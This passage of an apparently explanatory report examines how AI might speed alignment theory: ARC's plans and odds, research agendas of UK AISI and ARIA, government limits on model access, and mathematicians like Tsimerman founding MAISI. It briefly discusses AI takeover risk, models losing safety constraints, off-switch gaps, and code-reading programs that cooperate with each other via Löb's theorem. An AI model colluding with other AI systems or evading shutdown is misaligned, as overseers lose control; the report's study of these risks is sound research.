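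AI would speed up research during that time, but Christiano doubts that it would be good at everything the researchers needed. Its strategic decisions and conceptual research might still be "slop", which looks good in the short term but has little value. People would be busy with emergencies, and might not understand AI solutions in unfamiliar fields quickly enough to trust them. Even very competent AI systems would find it hard to divide the work among many copies in so little time.

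A simple model shows why extra copies might not help. Suppose that a research programme would take one researcher 24 months, of which 6 months consist of steps that each depend on the one before, and the other 18 can be divided freely. With $N$ equally able assistants, it takes

$$T = 6 + \frac{18}{N} \text{ months}.$$

Nine assistants finish in eight months, and 900 finish in just over six. If the delay lasts only five months, no number of assistants can finish in time. Faster models could shorten the six months of dependent steps, and so could researchers who complete some of those steps in advance, as Christiano wants ARC to do.

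Work done in advance may address the wrong problem. Christiano replies that his 2016 description of how advanced AI might look fits 2026 well, though he is judging his own forecast. He adds that the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI will probably be smaller than those of the past ten years. In his lectures, he says AI has already automated mathematics, and he expects AI capabilities to improve much faster within the next year or two as it automates AI research too. If he is right, ARC may soon find proofs very easy to get and still have little time to decide which ones it needs.

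Christiano's warning about conceptual research serves his interests, since he is hiring people to do it, but he does not exaggerate what they are likely to achieve. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals, and he estimates that its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20 percent to 19.6 percent. Winer puts the chance that ARC helps to prevent a catastrophe at 1 percent. That is comparable to the reduction of 0.4 percentage points in Christiano's example, so the two men disagree less than it seems when Winer's 1 percent is set against Christiano's 10 percent.

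Christiano also identifies a part of the programme that more proofs will not advance for now. ARC can define its current targets exactly, because they are about computations. Eventually, it will have to refer to things in the world that nobody has defined well, such as the presence of a diamond, as distinct from the observations a diamond normally causes. He would like to define the diamond as whatever causes those observations, but says his ideas about why this should work are far from complete.

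### What other groups plan

In *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda for its Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute lists problems for other researchers to work on and separates established problems from those on which it knows of no earlier work. One new problem is to find an upper limit on how quickly a model forgets its safety constraints during further training. Another is to formalise and test a conjecture about debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge their answers. The conjecture is that as the number of logical rules grows, the scope for false arguments shrinks faster than the scope for true ones.

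A funder could give the same list to AI models, but much of it is not well-posed. In the part on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge, three of the five new problems explicitly ask for something to be formalised. The institute has already narrowed broad concerns into questions, but its researchers still expect whoever takes them up to formulate them further before starting on a proof.

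ARIA envisions a more direct role for AI. Its *Mathematics for Safe AI* proposes to combine scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs, and asks whether advanced AI could greatly improve people's ability to model and control systems from the electricity grid to the immune system. If AI could build such models, it would be doing some of the formulation, because a proof that a controller never overloads a grid depends on an accurate description of the grid. This is an aim, so it doesn't show whether AI has yet sped up any theorist's work.

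### Access to models and people to run them

A group with money for compute also needs permission to use the best models. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners". It released the model to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after announcing that it was working with the government on the model's cybersecurity risks. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* adds that the government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company later released again. In April, according to thezvi's *AI #166*, the White House was effectively blocking Anthropic's plan to expand access to Claude Mythos from about 50 companies to about 120. Commercial timing can also delay access. In *AI #192*, thezvi complained that Google had announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October before outsiders could use it.

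Access to the strongest models matters because a larger budget may not make up for a weaker model, as the results on Bloom's Erdős problems suggest. OpenAI's mathematical results in October came from a model that no outside theorist could pay to use at the time. A two-week wait would hardly affect a theory group, but Christiano thinks ARC might find out within 6 to 12 months that its approach fails, and a three-month wait would take up a quarter to a half of that time. Governments have imposed these restrictions mainly because of the models' cybersecurity capabilities, so a group that wants only proofs may have to wait for reasons unrelated to its work. A funder could help by negotiating early access for several small groups together.

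The groups also need people to run the models and handle their output. ARC has only eight employees, according to Antena 3, and they spend part of their time on outsiders who offer AI-assisted work. In the comments on his post, Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models, a set of very small trained networks, would be a huge milestone. A participant in ARC's contest replied with a summary of some software, written by Anthropic's Fable model. The participant claimed that the software calculates the exact accuracy of one AlgZoo network, which has 432 parameters, from its weights. The code was private, but the participant offered to show it to anyone at ARC who had half an hour to spare.

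If the claim is correct, it could be valuable. ARC would first have to check the numbers, then decide whether the calculation counts as an explanation by its own standard, which requires a method that could scale to much larger networks. An engineer could check the numbers, but judging the explanation takes a theorist. Half an hour is manageable for one such offer, but fifty would take 25 hours, and AI makes these offers much easier to produce.

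Many theory groups are too small to hire their own automation lead. A funder could pay for one engineering team to serve several groups, which would spread the cost of scaffolds and of negotiating access. The team would be less useful for deciding what to automate, because that requires understanding each group's research well enough to know which tasks take up the group's time.

### Mathematicians moving into alignment

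AI could also ease the talent limit by leading mathematicians to change fields, even if it never learned to formulate alignment problems itself. Reese Pathak, a postdoctoral researcher in statistics at Berkeley, told Winer that AI systems were taking hours to solve problems he had expected to work on for years. He had just spent several weeks studying OpenAI's published results, some of them on questions he had worked on. Winer had felt something similar in 2023, shortly before he was due to start work with the string theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study, and he joined ARC the next year.

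alkjash, a mathematician who wants colleagues to make this move, argues that language models can now handle the machine learning, which leaves people to choose the right questions and find elegant ways to formalise them. The essay claims that nobody has better taste in such matters than mathematicians. It also notes that safety research already receives hundreds of millions of dollars a year and may soon receive ten times as much. LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers publish and discuss their work, automatically rejected the essay because alkjash had written it with AI help. Newcomers who rely on AI may therefore find it harder to get established researchers to read their work.

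The most prominent mathematician to make the move is Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who won the Fields Medal in July 2026. He announced at a press conference that he would work on AI safety at OpenAI, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. Globes' *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026), a Hebrew version of a Wall Street Journal profile, quotes his announcement.

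In September, Tsimerman and Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, wrote that Tsimerman had taken leave from Toronto to work at OpenAI and would be the institute's scientific director. But according to Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, he founded the institute instead of taking the OpenAI job. It is well established that he announced the job, but unclear whether he ever started it. He says MAISI will collaborate with OpenAI and other AI companies.

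Tsimerman criticizes current safety work because developers ask a model to behave well, check whether it does, and more or less stop there if it behaves well for long enough. He would prefer strict test procedures in which a model cannot carry out certain operations until some other condition holds, according to Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026). He admits that this is much easier to propose than to do. Someone would have to specify the operations and the conditions, and could leave a gap like the one in the off-switch example. His progress in algebraic geometry, which he made by bringing in a concept from mathematical logic, suggests that he might be good at this.

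MAISI plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, starting in January, with an initial $10 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. By Arb Research's estimates, 30 visitors would increase the number of alignment theorists by at least two-fifths and might triple it, though only for the semester. Teaching them might be manageable. If each visitor needed two hours a week with an experienced theorist, the teaching would take 60 hours a week, or one and a half full-time jobs. AI models could explain much of the background, so the theorists could spend those hours on questions of judgement.

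Which mathematicians join alignment theory matters, because those whose main strength is proving difficult theorems would bring the skill that AI is making easiest to obtain. A theory mentor at MATS writes that someone with great mathematical depth but no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful.

One of alkjash's examples shows both the attraction of the work and the difficulty. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Now suppose that the players are programs that can read each other's code, and that each cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Let $C$ be the statement that both cooperate, and let $\Box C$ mean that $C$ has a proof. If $C$ has a proof, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both do. The programs' logic can establish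 this, which means that it proves

$$\Box C \rightarrow C.$$

By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any suitable system that proves this statement also proves $C$. Both programs therefore cooperate if they can search long enough to find the proof. A logician can follow the argument without knowing machine learning. It takes a different kind of knowledge to decide whether real AI agents will ever resemble these programs, and whether people should want them to cooperate with each other this way.

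Some alignment researchers object that putting able people on the problem has not worked. From about 2012 to 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment group, presented alignment as more of a mathematical problem than a programming one, and people tried to divide it into pieces that mathematicians would enjoy. The institute later mostly gave up on completing its technical agenda in time. One researcher who doubts the approach thinks the important questions are conceptual and that newcomers seldom stay with them long enough to make progress. This researcher roughly estimates that three times as much alignment research as the field has produced in two decades would still not come close to a solution.

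The objection is strongest for questions that nobody has stated precisely. For example, some theorists want to know how an agent should reason about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. Before a mathematician can solve that problem, someone has to decide what properties a good answer should have. The objection is weaker for narrow problems, as the response to ARC's contest showed. More recruitment could also do harm if mathematicians enter the field through AI companies and end up making models more capable. Tsimerman first thought an AI company was the best place for him to work on safety.

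AI models have also begun to supply problems for the newcomers. While a mathematician was writing a survey to draw colleagues into AI safety, Claude and GPT models produced more than 100 pages of open problems in eight research agendas. The mathematician has released them for others to work on and describes them as very much a work in progress. If experienced theorists found even a few of these problems worth months of effort, that would be some evidence that AI can help formulate problems. MAISI could start testing this in its first semester by offering visitors a mix of such problems and ones that theorists wrote, without revealing which are which, and recording which ones the visitors are still working on a year later.
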